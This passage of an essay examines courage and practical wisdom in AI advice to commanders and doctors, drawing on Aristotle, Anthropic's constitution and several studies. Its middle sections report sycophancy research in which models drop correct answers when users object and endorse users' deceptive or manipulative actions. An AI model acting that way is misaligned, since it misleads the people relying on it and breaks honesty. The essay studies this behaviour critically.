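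A military AI might recommend a plan that seems strange to the commander. If she rejects it and does badly, she can defend herself by the accepted standards of her profession. If she follows it and it fails, she has to answer for a plan whose benefits she couldn't see. She therefore has a personal reason to reject the advice that might help most. Radiologists face the opposite pressure, since mock jurors tended to fault them for overruling an AI that was right. So a commander could need courage to follow an AI's strange advice, and a radiologist could need it to overrule an AI.

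Simpson also argues that responsibility can become so spread out that nobody deserves the full blame when something goes badly wrong, even if a person approved the plan. Keeping a person in charge therefore doesn't guarantee accountability. The argument from accountability is about who should decide, so it would still apply if a model's judgement were better than the commander's.

### Virtue as reliable behaviour

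Some engineers think we can set aside the question of whether a machine has *real* virtue. In *The Virtuous Machine*, Berberich and Diepold (2018) use "moral" the way AI researchers use "intelligent", to describe what a system does. Under their proposed moral Turing test, a machine is moral for all practical purposes if the people who deal with it can't tell its moral behaviour from a human's.

Berberich and Diepold borrow Aristotle's idea that people become virtuous through practice. Aristotle thought that the young can't have practical wisdom, because it depends on familiarity with particular cases. Berberich and Diepold compare this with reinforcement learning, in which a system acts, receives a reward or penalty, and adjusts. The reward could come from other people's reactions, from the machine's review of its own past actions, or from watching people of good character. They doubt that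 a separate "ethics module" would work, because Aristotle thought virtue belongs to the whole character.

Judging a model's courage by its behaviour suits anyone who has to rely on the model. A patient whose doctor consults an AI needs it to report a dangerous drug interaction even if the doctor would rather not hear about it. The patient's safety doesn't depend on whether the AI feels anything.

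Passing for human is too low a standard for courage, since plenty of humans give way under pressure. Aristotle's account of rashness suggests that a test of courage has to be hard enough for an imitation to fail. The rash man wants to look brave and imitates the brave man where he can, but he doesn't stand his ground when the danger is real. Aristotle adds that calm in a sudden alarm is better evidence of character than calm in a danger one has prepared for. For a model, this means testing it in situations that its developers didn't train it for and that don't look like tests.

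Kim (2026), in *The ASIR Courage Model*, goes further and defines courage, for people and AI systems alike, as a switch from silence to telling the truth. The switch happens when

$$\lambda(1+\gamma) + \psi > \theta + \phi.$$

Here $\lambda$ is openness, $\gamma$ is how much the relationship with the listener makes honesty easier, $\psi$ is the pressure that builds from staying silent, $\theta$ is how hard this truth is to say, and $\phi$ is the expected harm from saying it. With Kim's example values of $\lambda = 3$, $\psi = 1$, $\theta = 5$ and $\phi = 4$, the speaker tells the truth once $\gamma$ exceeds about 1.67.

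Kim tested the equation only in simulations, with values he chose, so it remains a proposal. It also conflicts with the ordinary idea of courage. Lowering the penalty for speaking makes the switch more likely, so the equation predicts the most "courage" where the truth is safest to tell, such as with a sympathetic friend, when speaking up usually takes little courage. The equation may still describe when people or models speak up.

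### What developers ask for and what models do

At least one developer explicitly aims for these qualities. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026) describes the character the company wants its Claude models to have, and Anthropic uses it in training them. The company says that rules are predictable, easy to check and hard to manipulate, but work badly in situations nobody foresaw. It mostly prefers to cultivate judgement, and keeps strict rules for cases such as those where mistakes would be very severe. It cares more about whether Claude acts well in a particular situation than about how well Claude discusses moral theory.

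The document also says that sometimes "being honest requires courage". Anthropic wants Claude to disagree with experts when it has good reason to, tell people things they may not want to hear, and avoid giving deliberately vague answers to placate someone, which the document calls epistemic cowardice.

The courage Anthropic asks of Claude is mainly about speech. Anthropic also asks Claude not to undermine legitimate human oversight, even when Claude is confident that it is right. Claude may openly refuse a task, but it shouldn't secretly work against the people supervising it. This is closer to Petrov telling his superiors that an alarm was false than to a soldier acting without orders.

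In Claude's constitution, Anthropic says it uses words such as "virtue" and "wisdom" partly because Claude learned from human writing and is likely to reason with human concepts. Anthropic is unsure whether Claude has any kind of consciousness or moral status, and it warns that Claude's behaviour may not always match the constitution. The constitution is therefore evidence of what Anthropic wants, and only tests can show how far Anthropic has succeeded.

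One relevant test is whether a model keeps a correct answer when a user objects. In *SycEval* (2025), Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues put mathematical and medical questions to GPT-4o, a Claude Sonnet model and Gemini 1.5 Pro, then challenged the answers. The models changed their answers in 58.2% of cases, from wrong to right in 43.5% of all cases and from right to wrong in 14.7%.

Three-quarters of the changes were improvements, so a model that never changed its answers would have done worse. But the 14.7% understates how often the models gave up right answers, because it is a share of all cases, including those where the first answer was wrong. If half of the first answers were right, the models changed about 29% of those to wrong ones. They were most likely to do so when the user cited a source for the wrong answer.

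In *Challenging the Evaluator* (2025), models were more likely to side with a user's counterargument when it came as a reply to their own answer than when they saw both positions together and had to judge between them. This suggests that the problem isn't only a lack of knowledge, since a model may be able to recognise the better answer and still abandon it. Evidence that a model recognises courage therefore can't replace evidence about its choices.

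Personal matters may be harder for models than mathematics. Myra Cheng and colleagues (2025) found that 11 models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did, even when the users described deceiving or manipulating someone. Participants rated the flattering answers as better. Kim cites earlier work by Sharma and colleagues, which found the same preference and attributed some of the flattery to it, because developers train models on people's ratings. A model trained this way resembles Aristotle's citizen who fights for honours, except that the model is sometimes rewarded for giving way.

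All of these models are older than Anthropic's constitution, so the results don't show whether the constitution works. Current models may be firmer, and a hospital could check this by having staff challenge a model's right and wrong answers equally often and with equal confidence. A good model would keep most of its right answers and give up most of its wrong ones, while a stubborn model would keep both kinds.

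### Whether reliance weakens people's own judgement

If people become wise and brave through practice, they may lose these qualities by deferring to a machine. Ringquist and Thompson (2026), who teach at the US Army's staff college, make this argument about military commanders in *Artificial Intelligence and Data Biases*. They draw on Aristotle's view that people become brave by doing brave things, and reason that deferring is a habit too. A commander who accepts an AI's recommendation every day gets less practice at noticing what matters morally, even if the recommendations are good. Ringquist and Thompson call the result moral deskilling. They don't want commanders to reject AI, and say that someone who routinely ignores a useful tool may lack prudence.

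The argument is plausible, but its proponents don't measure any commander's judgement. They discuss Israel's use of AI to speed up targeting in Gaza but explicitly decline to say whether it deskilled the officers involved.

The best evidence of deskilling concerns perception rather than judgement. Budzyń and colleagues reported in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* in 2025 on colonoscopies at four centres in Poland, where doctors had begun to use AI to spot growths in the bowel. In examinations without AI, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of patients before the AI was introduced and 22.4% afterwards. The fall is worrying, but the AI was not assigned at random, and changes in the patients or the doctors' workload may have contributed. A doctor could also get worse at spotting growths without getting worse at deciding whether a frail patient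 should have the examination.

Evidence about practical wisdom would have to come from difficult decisions about values. Researchers could follow officers or doctors for several years, some with AI advice and some without, and then give them all hard cases to decide unaided. Panels that didn't know who had used AI could judge whether each person had noticed what mattered and given good reasons. Panel members would disagree about some cases, but they could probably agree when an officer had overlooked something important, such as refugees on a bridge.

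People may also not have been gaining much wisdom before AI arrived. Years of experience did not predict which bail judges overrode their algorithm well, perhaps because those judges seldom learned what happened to the defendants afterwards. An AI could even help by requiring people to give their own view first, to keep them in practice, and later showing them how the case turned out.
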